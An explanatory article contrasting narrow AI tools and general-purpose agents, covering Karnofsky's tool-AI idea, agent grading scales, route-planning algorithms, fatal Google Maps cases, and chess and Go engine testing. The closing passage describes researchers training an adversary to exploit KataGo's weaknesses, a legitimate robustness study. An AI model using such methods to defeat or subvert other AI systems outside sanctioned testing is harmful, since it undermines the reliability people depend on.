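# Narrow AI tools and general-purpose agents, and why regulators treat them differently

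## What separates a tool from a general-purpose agent

Some artificial intelligence (AI) products do one kind of job: a route planner finds a quick way between two places, a chess engine picks moves, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into. Others carry out open-ended instructions given in ordinary language, using whatever software and accounts the user lets them reach. Regulators increasingly treat the two groups differently. People often call them "narrow tools" and "general agents", which combines two separate distinctions.

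One request shows both. Suppose a traveller asks three systems, "get me to the airport".

A route planner such as Google Maps compares possible routes and shows the best one on a map. The traveller still has to drive, and can ignore the advice. A self-driving taxi also works out a route, but then drives it. This is now an ordinary service in several American cities. Waymo, which runs the largest such fleet in the United States, has let anyone in San Antonio hail a driverless car to the city's international airport since 14 October 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). A general-purpose agent might look up the flight, order a car, pay for it and email the hotel about an early departure. Muse, an agent from Facebook's parent company Meta, can shop, send emails and plan trips (Bell, *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, 2026). Few people hand over such errands so far. Uber, DoorDash and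 Airbnb report only hundreds of agent-made transactions on their platforms (TechSpot, *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI*, 2026).

A route planner and a self-driving taxi have low generality, meaning that they can do only a small range of tasks competently, in this case getting from one place to another. The taxi and a general-purpose agent both have a good deal of autonomy, because they act without waiting for a person to approve each step. A chatbot with no access to other software has high generality but little autonomy, since it can discuss airports, visas or Roman history but cannot book the car. Here, a tool is a system that gives its result to a person, who decides what to do with it, and an agent is one that itself takes actions towards a goal. Either can be narrow or broad.

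Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used the term "agent" since the 1970s without a standard definition. Even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on who controls the process, and requires the language model to "dynamically direct" its own process and its use of other software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, avoided the dispute by setting criteria for inclusion. A product had to make at least three calls to other software on its own, be able to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. GitHub Copilot was excluded because it helps only with programming. Claude Code was included, although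 Anthropic sells it as a programming product, because a system that can write and run code can use that ability for many other tasks.

### Karnofsky's distinction

The contrast between tool and agent that later debates took up comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. On 10 May 2011, Karnofsky spoke by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more capable than people. The central question in their edited transcript and follow-up emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is why a computer that could calculate what the world would look like after each possible action should do anything more than report the answer.

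In his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of a tool in an email of 15 May 2011. The user enters a destination, the program only returns directions, and the user can change the settings and try again. Karnofsky wrote that "Google Maps doesn't drive your car" unless someone connects the car to it, which seemed to him "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn had already objected that a trivial "master" program could turn such a system into an agent, and Karnofsky later agreed that this was probably right.

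The better-known statement came a year later, on 11 May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where Karnofsky (2012) criticised the charity for neglecting the idea. Many accounts date the distinction from this essay, and the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that carried it, credits it with the term "tool AI". The essay describes each kind of system as following two instructions. The first, which is the same for both, is to find the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. For the second, an agent executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well.

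So the difference lies entirely in the second instruction, and the same calculating machinery can serve as a tool or an agent. Karnofsky gave the example of Watson, the IBM program that competed on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. On the show it acted as an agent by answering aloud, but its operators could have used it as a tool by having it list its candidate answers with a score beside each. The definition also doesn't require a tool to be narrow. Karnofsky argued that a tool with general intelligence, which nobody had then built, was a safer aim than an equally intelligent agent.

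Connecting route planning to a steering wheel was not easy, but companies were tempted enough to do it. Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

### How developers build each kind

Engineers can write some narrow systems by hand. A basic route planner stores the road network and follows a fixed procedure to find the shortest route through it. When nobody knows how to write the procedure, developers train a system on examples instead. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, supervised learning, in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Developers collect inputs with the right answer for each, such as past loan applications with a record of who repaid.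 They adjust the system until it reproduces those answers, then test it on cases they kept out of training. Before any of this starts, someone has decided what the task is, and the data reflect that decision.

AlphaFold broadly fits the pattern. Its inputs are the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and the answers it trained on are structures that laboratories had already measured. Game-playing programs often learn from practice as well, so Wang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that narrow systems use supervised learning almost exclusively. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on professional games and then on games against itself. Its developers still fixed the task in advance, and the rules of Go determined who had won.

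A general-purpose model starts without a task of that sort. Its developers gather an enormous body of text, hide some of the words and train the model to fill them in. This is called self-supervised learning, and nobody has to label the data because the hidden words serve as the answers. Chatbots are mostly built on a close variant, predicting the next word. Filling the gaps in an atlas, a legal judgment and a computer program requires learning quite different regularities, and a model that does well on all of them ends up with an internal representation of words that it can apply to tasks for which nobody trained it. The model can be useful whether or not that representation amounts to "meaning", a question Wang and colleagues leave open.

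Further training, or fine-tuning, can then adapt the model to follow instructions or to do better in a particular field. Fine-tuning changes an existing model, whereas moving a narrow system to a new task usually means rebuilding it. A company can fine-tune a model without knowing how its makers built it, and the makers need not know what the company wants it for. Some systems are hard to classify as narrow or general-purpose. BERT, an early language model from Google, was trained with self-supervision but does not write fluent text, and some developers use self-supervision for a single specialised task.

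A general-purpose model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that treats some of its output as commands. For example, if the model produces a request to search for flights, the scaffolding runs the search and feeds the results back as new text. The model then produces its next request, and the loop continues until the job is finished or something stops it. How much the agent can do depends heavily on what the scaffolding connects it to.

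### Four dimensions

Real systems fall between tool and agent, and between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and drew four properties from them, each graded from 0 to 5.

Autonomy (A) is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Its scale is based on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.1, a system automates a single task and a person directly oversees everything else. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone, but only in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight anywhere.

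Efficacy (E) is a system's power to affect its environment. The grade combines that power with how much the environment matters. A simulation that people can reset counts least, a "mediated" environment, where the system acts only through what people do with its output, counts for more, and the physical world counts most. A system with a small repertoire of actions in a simulation gets E.1, and each step up in power or environment adds one, up to E.5 for near-complete control of a physical environment. A system that can only observe gets E.0 in any environment. This dimension comes closest to Karnofsky's distinction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars.

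Goal complexity (GC) is how much planning a goal requires. At GC.1, the system pursues a single goal fairly directly. At GC.2, it still has a single goal, but reaching it takes a more complicated series of actions. By GC.4, the system breaks a goal into many smaller ones and has to balance and order them. Generality (G) starts at G.1 with one speciality, such as a single game. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 covers several quite different fields, and G.5 covers every human cognitive task.

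Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored the first four systems below. The two rows marked "estimate" use their definitions to score other systems, and another reader could reasonably place some of those scores a grade higher or lower.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | G.1 | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 |
| Waymo | G.2 | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | G.3 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 |
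| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | G.3 | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 |
| Route planner (estimate) | G.1 | A.1 | E.2 | GC.1 |
| AlphaFold (estimate) | G.1 | A.1 | E.2 | GC.1 |

The two language models are old and serve only to illustrate the scale; newer agents can do far more.

The route planner's estimated grades reflect that it automates one task, finding a path, and affects traffic only through drivers who follow its advice. AlphaFold gets the same grades for much the same reasons. It predicts a structure, and a researcher decides whether to act on it. One could argue for E.3, given how many laboratories rely on its predictions, and for G.2 for the 2024 version, AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold gets the same goal complexity grade as the route planner, even though predicting a protein's shape defeated biologists for decades, because goal complexity measures the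 planning that a goal requires, and a very hard prediction may need none.

Waymo is the most useful row in the table because it shows that a narrow system is not necessarily a tool. Its generality is G.2, below that of either language model, because it performs only the tasks that make up driving. Yet it has the highest autonomy and efficacy in the table. It steers through traffic without a human driver, though it may ask remote staff for help in unusual cases, and nobody can undo a collision. AlphaGo is a lower-stakes example, since it chooses and plays its own moves but can only play Go.

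The grades rank systems but do not measure the distances between them, so A.4 is not twice A.2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the efficacy grades as rough guidance. They profile a system as people use it, so the same model can get quite different grades once someone connects it to a browser or a bank account.

### Narrow, reliable, passive and harmless

The four dimensions do not measure reliability, which is how consistently a system gives correct results under stated conditions. AlphaFold's entries in the table would be the same even if half its predictions were wrong. Only testing can establish reliability, and although a narrow task makes a system easier to test, the system may still be unreliable.

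A passive system, one that only reports to a person, also has influence. Staufer and colleagues observe that chatbots often do harm when people act on what they produce, while agents can do harm directly. Narrow systems that score job applicants, borrowers or prospective tenants work through people in the same way. An employer or landlord may make the final decision, but a biased score can still keep someone from getting a job or a home. In an email of 13 May 2011, Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that a sufficiently powerful tool would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since a person could use its advice to take control of the world.

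In a more current example from biology, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the international scientific assessment of that name, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. The figure does not count harm that has already happened. Making these tools more reliable would not ease the concern, since accurate results help malicious users as much as honest ones.

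The distinction between narrow and general-purpose systems matters to regulators because it affects what anyone can test and who can foresee harm. A fixed task gives evaluators a definite target and a bounded set of inputs, which a general-purpose model lacks. The developer of a tenant-screening system knows what landlords will use it for, but the developer of a general-purpose model may never learn what another company has built on it.

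## What a route planner guarantees

A route planner can find the best route through its map, and a separate program can then prove that no better one exists. Few AI systems can offer such a guarantee. But the proof covers only the map and the travel times stored with it, and either can be wrong.

### Finding the shortest route

Route planners treat a road network as a weighted graph, in which points represent junctions and the links between them, called edges, represent stretches of road. Each edge has a weight, usually the time it takes to drive. Edges run one way, so the two directions of a street can have different weights. The best route is the chain of edges from start to destination with the lowest total weight.

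A small road network has a start S, a destination T and two junctions, A and B, in between. Driving from S to A takes 2 minutes, S to B takes 5, A to B takes 1, A to T takes 7 and B to T takes 3. There are few enough routes to list them all: S–A–T takes 9 minutes, S–B–T takes 8 and S–A–B–T takes 6. A real map has far too many. The standard way to find the fastest route without listing every one is a procedure that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1956 and published in 1959.

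Dijkstra's algorithm stores the shortest time found so far from the start to each junction. At first, S has a time of 0 and the other junctions have none. The program then repeats two steps. It "settles" the junction with the lowest time among those still open, meaning it treats that time as final. It then follows each road out of that junction and updates a neighbour's time if the new one is lower.

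| Junction settled | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | – | – | – |
| S | 0 | 2 | 5 | – |
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| T | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The program first gives B a time of 5, using the direct road, then lowers it to 3 using the route through A before settling B. Once a junction is settled, its time cannot fall again, because any other route to it would pass through a junction that is still open. Every open junction has a time at least as high, and no road takes less than zero minutes. An electric car's energy use on a road can be negative, because the car recovers charge going downhill, so a planner that minimises energy needs a modified method. The algorithm can also handle costs that change during the day, provided that a driver who enters a road later never leaves it earlier.

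Dijkstra's algorithm searches in every direction, so a search from Paris to Berlin also explores the roads towards Spain. A variant called A* (pronounced "A star") reduces this unnecessary searching. For each junction it reaches, it adds the travel time so far to an estimate of the time remaining, and it next explores from the junction with the lowest total. One common estimate is the straight-line distance to the destination divided by the highest speed on any road.

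The program always finds the fastest route as long as its estimate never exceeds the true remaining time. Suppose it estimates the time from B to T at 7 minutes when it is really 3, and correctly estimates the time from A at 4. After it settles S and A, B has a sum of 3 + 7 = 10, while T has a sum of 9 by the direct road from A. The program settles T and reports 9 minutes, missing the 6-minute route through B. A stricter condition is that the estimate never falls by more than a road's travel time from one end of the road to the other. If this holds, the program never has to reopen a junction it has settled.

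Even A* is slow across a continent, so large services do much of the computation before anyone asks for a route. One widely used method, contraction hierarchies, ranks junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, from least to most important. Whenever a removal would break a fastest path, the program adds a shortcut with the same total travel time. In the example, removing B would break the path A–B–T, which takes 4 minutes compared with 7 by the direct road, so the program adds a 4-minute shortcut from A to T. When a request arrives, the program searches forwards from the start and backwards from the destination, moving only towards more important junctions. It visits a tiny fraction of the map, then replaces the shortcuts with the real roads they represent.

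The result is exact, like Dijkstra's, but a traffic jam can make the stored shortcuts out of date. Customizable methods therefore separate the slow preparation, which depends only on how the roads connect, from a quicker step that fills in current travel times. The survey *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) cites a customizable form of contraction hierarchies from 2014. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026) is a more recent effort to speed up this kind of planning.

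### Checking the answer

A second program can check the result without information about how the first one found it. It needs the travel time along each edge, the proposed route and a time for every junction. It first confirms that the start, S, has a time of 0. Then, for each edge, it tests whether the time at the far end is at most the time at the near end plus the travel time along the edge.

| Edge | Time at far end | Time at near end + cost | Passes? |
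|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Yes |
| S to B | 3 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Yes |
| A to B | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Yes |
| A to T | 6 | 2 + 7 = 9 | Yes |
| B to T | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Yes |

These five tests cover every possible route. Along any route from S to T, the recorded time rises at each edge by no more than that edge's travel time. It rises by 6 in all, so the travel times along the route must add up to at least 6.

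The tests show that no route can take less than 6 minutes, but not that any route takes only 6. Every edge would also pass if every junction had a time of 0. So the checker also adds up the times along the proposed route, S–A–B–T, and gets 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, which shows that the route is optimal.

A wrong answer fails the check, and the edge that fails shows where the mistake is. Suppose a faulty planner proposed S–B–T, with times of 2 at A, 5 at B and 8 at T. The edge from A to B would fail, because the time at B is more than the time at A plus the 1 it takes to travel between them (5 > 2 + 1). That edge is part of the faster route the planner missed.

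### Where the travel times come from

The proof assumes that the five travel times are correct. If heavy traffic made the road from B to T take 8 minutes instead of 3, the recommended route would take 11 minutes, while S–A–T would take 9. The checker would still pass the old answer because it uses the stored times. Travel times on real roads depend on future traffic, and map companies estimate them with machine learning.

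*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Google and DeepMind put into service to calculate estimated times of arrival (ETAs). The system grouped road segments, each typically 50 to 100 metres long, into "supersegments" of about 20. A graph neural network, a kind of model that passes information between connected points, learned to predict the travel time for each supersegment. Its inputs included recent speeds, average speeds at that time of day and week over the previous 17 weeks, and road type.

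The network made separate predictions for cars entering the supersegment immediately and 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes later. To time a whole trip, the system worked along the route in order. If the first stretches would take 15 minutes, it took the predictions for the next stretch at 10 and 20 minutes ahead and interpolated between them. Another program had already suggested the route, so the network only estimated how long it would take.

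Google mainly measured how often the estimate missed the real travel time by more than "some threshold". The network cut such misses by more than 40% in cities like Sydney, compared with the previous system. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues also compared methods on complete trips during one week in January 2021. The table gives, in seconds, the root mean squared error, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily.

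| City | Live speeds only | Historical speeds only | Learned model that ignores road connections | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 130.1 | 154.8 | 119.8 | 118.6 |
| Los Angeles | 154.2 | 171.3 | 139.0 | 138.1 |
| Tokyo | 211.9 | 250.3 | 182.7 | 182.0 |
| Singapore | 127.5 | 138.6 | 109.4 | 108.8 |

The network's error was 9% to 15% lower than the error from using live speeds alone, though part of that improvement may come from backup models that only the two learned systems could use. Information about which roads connect reduced the error by only about a second. Even the best method was typically off by two to three minutes, which could easily be more than the difference between two competing routes.

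Predictions also get less accurate further into the future. In tests on single supersegments in New York, the network's error rose from about 37 seconds for a car entering immediately to 47 seconds for one entering an hour later. The error for predictions based on live speeds alone rose from 42 to 70 seconds.

Baidu Maps, a Chinese service, divides the work in much the same way. According to *DuETA* (2022), which presents its model of how congestion spreads, the navigation service first produces several candidate routes, each usually with hundreds of road segments. The model then predicts a travel time for each route and departure time. Google's and Baidu's current models have probably improved on these versions, but a better model only makes the predicted times more accurate, and they remain predictions that a checker cannot confirm.

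### When the map is wrong

A late arrival is a minor failure. The planner fails much more seriously when its graph includes a road that no longer exists.

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 when his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. He was driving home in the dark and rain from a party in a neighbourhood he did not know. His family sued Google for negligence in September 2023, as Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press. According to the complaint, the bridge had collapsed in 2013 and Google Maps still showed it as passable.

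The family's case relies heavily on evidence that Google had already been told about the collapse. A resident reported it in September 2020 through the app's "suggest an edit" feature, and Google confirmed in November that it was reviewing her report. According to the complaint, Google did nothing further, and the map still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023, six months after the family's lawyers had reported the death. WCNC, a Charlotte television station, reported that the rival app MapQuest did show a break in the road.

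The complaint also argues that Google should have noticed from its own traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. This is a reasonable point about how such systems work. A road that nobody uses produces no travel times, and the system that Derrow-Pinion and colleagues describe used backup models to fill such gaps. A missing bridge could therefore keep a plausible travel time indefinitely, unless a separate process flagged the lack of traffic. It is unknown whether this happened in Hickory.

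Others besides Google may be at fault. The family also sued the companies and the man it holds responsible for the bridge, and the state highway patrol said the barriers were missing because of vandalism, according to Straight Arrow's *Family sues Google over man’s death after he followed Maps’ directions*. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. The reports date from the filing, before any court had ruled on the claims.

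Three men driving to a wedding died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh in November 2024 when their car fell from an incomplete bridge into the Ramganga river. Police said Google Maps had led the driver onto the bridge. Floods had reportedly brought down part of it earlier that year, and there were no barricades or warning signs, according to the Daily Mirror's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps*.

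Police opened a case against four engineers from the state's public works department. Rediff (2024) reported that police were also investigating a regional Google Maps official but had not yet named him in the case, while the Daily Mirror reported that the complaint, for culpable homicide, already included an unnamed Google official. Google said it was cooperating. Both reports cover only the investigation, so they do not establish that anyone at Google broke the law.

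Google says it has also started to roll out spoken and visual alerts for accident-prone areas in four Indian cities, using data from city authorities. Such alerts can cover only dangers that an authority has recorded.

### Traffic on side streets

A route can be accurate and safe for the driver and still cause trouble for other people. Suppose the road from A to B is a quiet residential street. Driving it takes 1 minute when it is empty, plus an extra minute for every 100 cars an hour that use it. Travel times on the other roads stay the same however many cars use them. Each hour, 400 drivers want to get from S to T.

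Without the residential street, the drivers would all take S–B–T and arrive in 8 minutes. Once a planner shows them the 6-minute route, drivers move onto the street until it is no faster than the main road. At 200 cars an hour, the street takes 3 minutes and the trip takes 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Every driver still spends 8 minutes on the road, and the residents have 200 more cars an hour outside their homes. If the planner were slow to update and sent all 400 drivers that way, the trip would take 10 minutes and the drivers would be worse off too.

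The calculation is correct. It counts drivers' time but not noise, fumes or the risk to a child crossing the street. If a map company added a 3-minute penalty to the residential street, the same algorithm would keep everyone on the main road. Either answer would pass the checker, so someone has to decide whose interests the calculation should reflect. The example shows only how diversion can arise. Measuring it on real streets would take traffic counts from before and after drivers began using the apps.

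### Who decides to follow the route

At least one American court has given considerable weight to users' own responsibility when they follow a planner's advice. Lauren Rosenberg sued Google after its walking directions took her along a busy Utah highway with no sidewalks, where a car hit her. A trial court dismissed her claim against Google on 27 May 2011 (Balasubramani, *Injured Pedestrian Can’t Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information*).

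The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects “Negligent Directions” Claim Against Google* reproduces much of the judge's reasoning. The judge accepted that harm was foreseeable when directions led someone along a dangerous road, but found that Google had no special relationship with Rosenberg and that injury was unlikely unless a pedestrian crossed without due care. The judge also treated Google as a publisher, like the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia, and thought that checking every part of every route would be onerous. The judge added that making Google responsible would weaken pedestrians' duty to look after their own safety.

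That reasoning fits the Paxson case less well. A pedestrian can see traffic coming, but a driver on an unlit road may not see in time that a bridge is missing. If the family's account is right, Google only needed to act on a report about one bridge, not inspect every route in the world. Google might still argue that Paxson was careless. North Carolina recognises contributory negligence, under which a claimant's own carelessness can defeat an ordinary negligence claim.

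Courts may also move away from treating apps as publishers. Under product liability law, a seller can be liable for harm from a defective product even without proof of carelessness. According to *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2025), no American appeals court has directly decided whether consumer software counts as a product. Trial courts disagree, although two treated the Uber and Grindr apps as products in 2024. Sanchez proposes counting any app or feature with an interface meant for consumers as a product, which would presumably include Google Maps. Courts still reject product claims over an app's content, so a case like Paxson's could depend on whether the court sees a wrong map as content, like an error in a book, or as a defect in how the app handles reports.

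The bridge deaths are weak evidence that people follow navigation apps uncritically, although they are often cited as examples. News reports cover the disasters but not the many occasions when a driver notices a problem and turns round, so they cannot show how often people follow bad directions. The victims also had little reason to doubt the route, since neither bridge had a barrier in place.

Local people in Uttar Pradesh knew to avoid the bridge, and those in Hickory had spent years asking for repairs and barricades. The people who died were unfamiliar with the area. Drivers can overrule a planner when they know something that is missing from its data, but they often use one because they don't know the roads.

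## How strong and how reliable chess and Go engines are

Chess engines beat every human player, but in most positions nobody can prove that an engine's move is the best one, because there are too many possible continuations to follow them all to the end of the game. Instead, an engine looks a limited distance ahead and estimates which side is doing better there. Its developers judge it by its results over thousands of games, which measure average strength but can miss specific weaknesses. In Go, researchers have built opponents that beat a superhuman program almost every time, even though these opponents lose to amateurs.

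### How an engine searches

Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, regularly wins championships between chess engines. The Stockfish project describes version 18 as stronger than any human even on old hardware. On the fastest machines it searches more than 500 million positions a second.

The simplest part of the program is the legal-move generator, ordinary code that lists every move the rules allow in a position. The rest of the program only chooses from this list, so the engine cannot play an illegal move unless the generator has a bug. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, also prints an error message and shuts down if it receives an invalid position.

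To choose a move, the engine uses minimax search, which assumes that each side will pick its own best move. If the engine can play A, B or C, and the opponent has two replies to each, the engine scores the six resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers in its own favour.

| Engine's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +3 |
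| B | −1 | Not examined | −1 at most |
| C | +4 | +7 | +4 |

The opponent would answer A with the reply that leaves the engine at +3, so A is worth +3. The first reply to B leaves the engine at −1. The opponent can always choose that reply, so B is worth at most −1 and the engine can skip the other reply, whatever its score. C is worth +4, so the engine plays C.

Skipping the second reply to B is an example of alpha-beta pruning. As it searches, the engine keeps track of alpha, the score it can already guarantee itself, and beta, the highest score the opponent has to allow. It abandons a branch once the result can no longer fall between them. If each side always had 30 moves, a search four moves deep would have to score 810,000 final positions. With pruning, it could need as few as 1,799 if it examined the best moves first. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, a description of Stockfish as a test of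 computer hardware, adds that the engine stores results for positions it has visited, which saves work when it reaches them again.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as examining every line to the same depth, but the scores it compares are estimates, like the travel times in a route planner. Stockfish also takes shortcuts that can go wrong. In null-move pruning, the engine tests what would happen if the side to move passed. If that side would still be doing well enough to end the search of that branch, the engine skips the rest of the branch, assuming that a real move would be at least as good as passing. This assumption fails in some endgames, where every available move makes the position worse.

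### From hand-written rules to a learned network

The evaluation function produces the scores. For years, Stockfish used rules in which experts had assigned values to chess concepts such as king safety. In August 2020 the project added an alternative, a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from the scores of millions of positions that an engine had searched to a moderate depth. A typical move changes little on the board, so the program recalculates only part of the network each time, which lets an ordinary processor run it quickly.

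In a match of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 63%, which corresponds to a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A player who is d points stronger should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) on average, which is 91% for a lead of 400 points.

Stockfish's developers later deleted its hand-written rules. The rules made up roughly a quarter of the program's code, and removing them weakened the engine by only about 2 Elo points, according to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. Version 16.1 was the first Stockfish release to rely entirely on neural networks. A programmer could read the old rules to find out why the engine preferred one position to another. This is much harder with a network, which is justified by the games it wins.

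### AlphaZero's approach

Recent Stockfish networks were trained on positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, a different kind of engine. Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the similar design of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program.

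Its network gives two kinds of output for a position: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses both. The program repeatedly walks down the tree of possible moves, adds a new position at the end, and uses the network's estimate for it to update the averages along the way. At each step of the walk it takes the move with the highest value of

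Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of earlier visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all the moves and c is a constant.

Suppose there are two moves and c is 1. The first has an average of 0.60, a probability of 0.6 and 81 visits, and the second has 0.50, 0.4 and 19 visits. The first gets 0.60 + 0.6 × 10/82, or about 0.67, and the second gets 0.50 + 0.4 × 10/20 = 0.70. The program visits the second move next, although that move has a lower average, because it has had far fewer visits.

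During training, the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win, which improves the next round of searches. Relying on the network to guide the search is also a weakness. If its predictions are badly wrong for a type of position, the search may mostly explore other lines of play.

### Testing a change

The Stockfish project tests each new shortcut or network by having the old and new versions play each other, because nobody can prove that a change makes the engine stronger. Its public testing system, Fishtest, runs the games on volunteers' computers, according to Stockfish's *Get Involved*. Most improvements are tiny, so Fishtest needs a rule for deciding when it has run enough games.

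The rule is a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses, such as that a change is worth 0 Elo points and that it is worth 2. For each result, the system divides the probability of that result under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first, then adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total called the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). The LLR rises when the results fit the 2-point hypothesis better and falls when they fit the 0-point one better.

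The permitted error rates set the bounds at which the test stops. If α is the chance of accepting a worthless change and β the chance of rejecting a good one, the upper bound is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower bound is ln(β/(1 − α)). Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* sets both error rates to 5% in its examples, as Fishtest does. This gives an upper bound of ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94, and a lower bound of about −2.94.

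A simplified case shows why the tests take so long. Suppose there are no draws, and the test compares two hypotheses: that the new version wins 50% of its games, and that it wins 51%. Each win adds ln(0.51/0.50), about 0.0198, to a running total, and each loss subtracts about 0.0202. If the new version does win 51%, a gain of 7 Elo points, the total rises by only 0.0002 per game on average, so the test needs around 13,000 games.

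Fishtest itself uses a more elaborate model, described in Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*. It counts games in pairs, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins, which needs much less computing than counting single games. Fishtest also expresses the hypotheses in "normalized" Elo, so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how often the engines draw.

A February 2026 change made Stockfish use null-move pruning more often when its position was improving. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records the tests. In games with about ten seconds a side, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reached 2.94 after 89,472 games, of which the new version won 23,291 and lost 22,895. It then passed a test with a stricter pair of hypotheses after another 95,880 games, played with about a minute a side. The new version scored about 50.2% in each test, equivalent to a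 gain of roughly 1.5 Elo points. This probably overstates the gain slightly, because a test that stops when the LLR reaches an upper bound tends to stop when the new version has been lucky.

A worthless change to Stockfish has about a 5% chance of passing the first test and a smaller chance of passing the second, so fewer than 1 in 400 should pass both. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* says the maintainers may still reject a change that passes if it adds too much complexity. Small gains have added up to make version 19 up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18.

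These tests are unusually careful, but they mostly pit Stockfish against a near copy of itself, starting from a prepared set of openings. A change that caused a disastrous move in one game in a million could still pass easily.

### Endgames with exact answers

When only a few pieces remain, a computer can replace estimates with exact results. An endgame tablebase records whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw if both sides play perfectly.

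A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. It first marks as lost every position in which the side to move is checkmated. It then marks a position as won if any move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. If the table also gives the number of moves to mate, a second program can check it one entry at a time. For example, a position listed as a win in five moves must have a move to one where the opponent loses in four more.

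revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, announced the first free set covering every ending with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. There are about 420 trillion legal seven-piece positions, and nearly 100 times as many with eight. Lichess' *Op1*, from the charity that runs the chess site of that name, describes a partial eight-piece set that takes up 63 tebibytes. It covers positions where a white and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice. Lichess says a full set is "not on the horizon", and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces.

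Solving one eight-piece chess ending, a rook and three pawns against a rook and pawn, requires solving 175 other eight-piece endings, because each pawn can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Considering only promotion to a queen would reduce this to 8, but some results would be wrong.

It took about thirty years to establish convincingly that a single bishop move would have saved an endgame from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. The tablebase now confirms this immediately. But its answers are exact only under the rules its builders chose. The new tables leave out castling. They also measure the distance to the next capture, promotion or mate, so some of their wins may be draws under the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Lichess flags the uncertain cases.

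Exact answers also let researchers count an engine's mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) did this for AlphaZero-style programs playing Connect Four and Chomp, two small games that a computer can solve completely. The programs played strongly but persistently strayed from the moves that perfect play requires. Using the exact solutions in training brought them substantially closer to perfect play.

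### Opponents built to beat KataGo

No computer can solve full-sized Go, so Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to find KataGo's mistakes. The adversary had no special moves and learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could consult but not inspect or change. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

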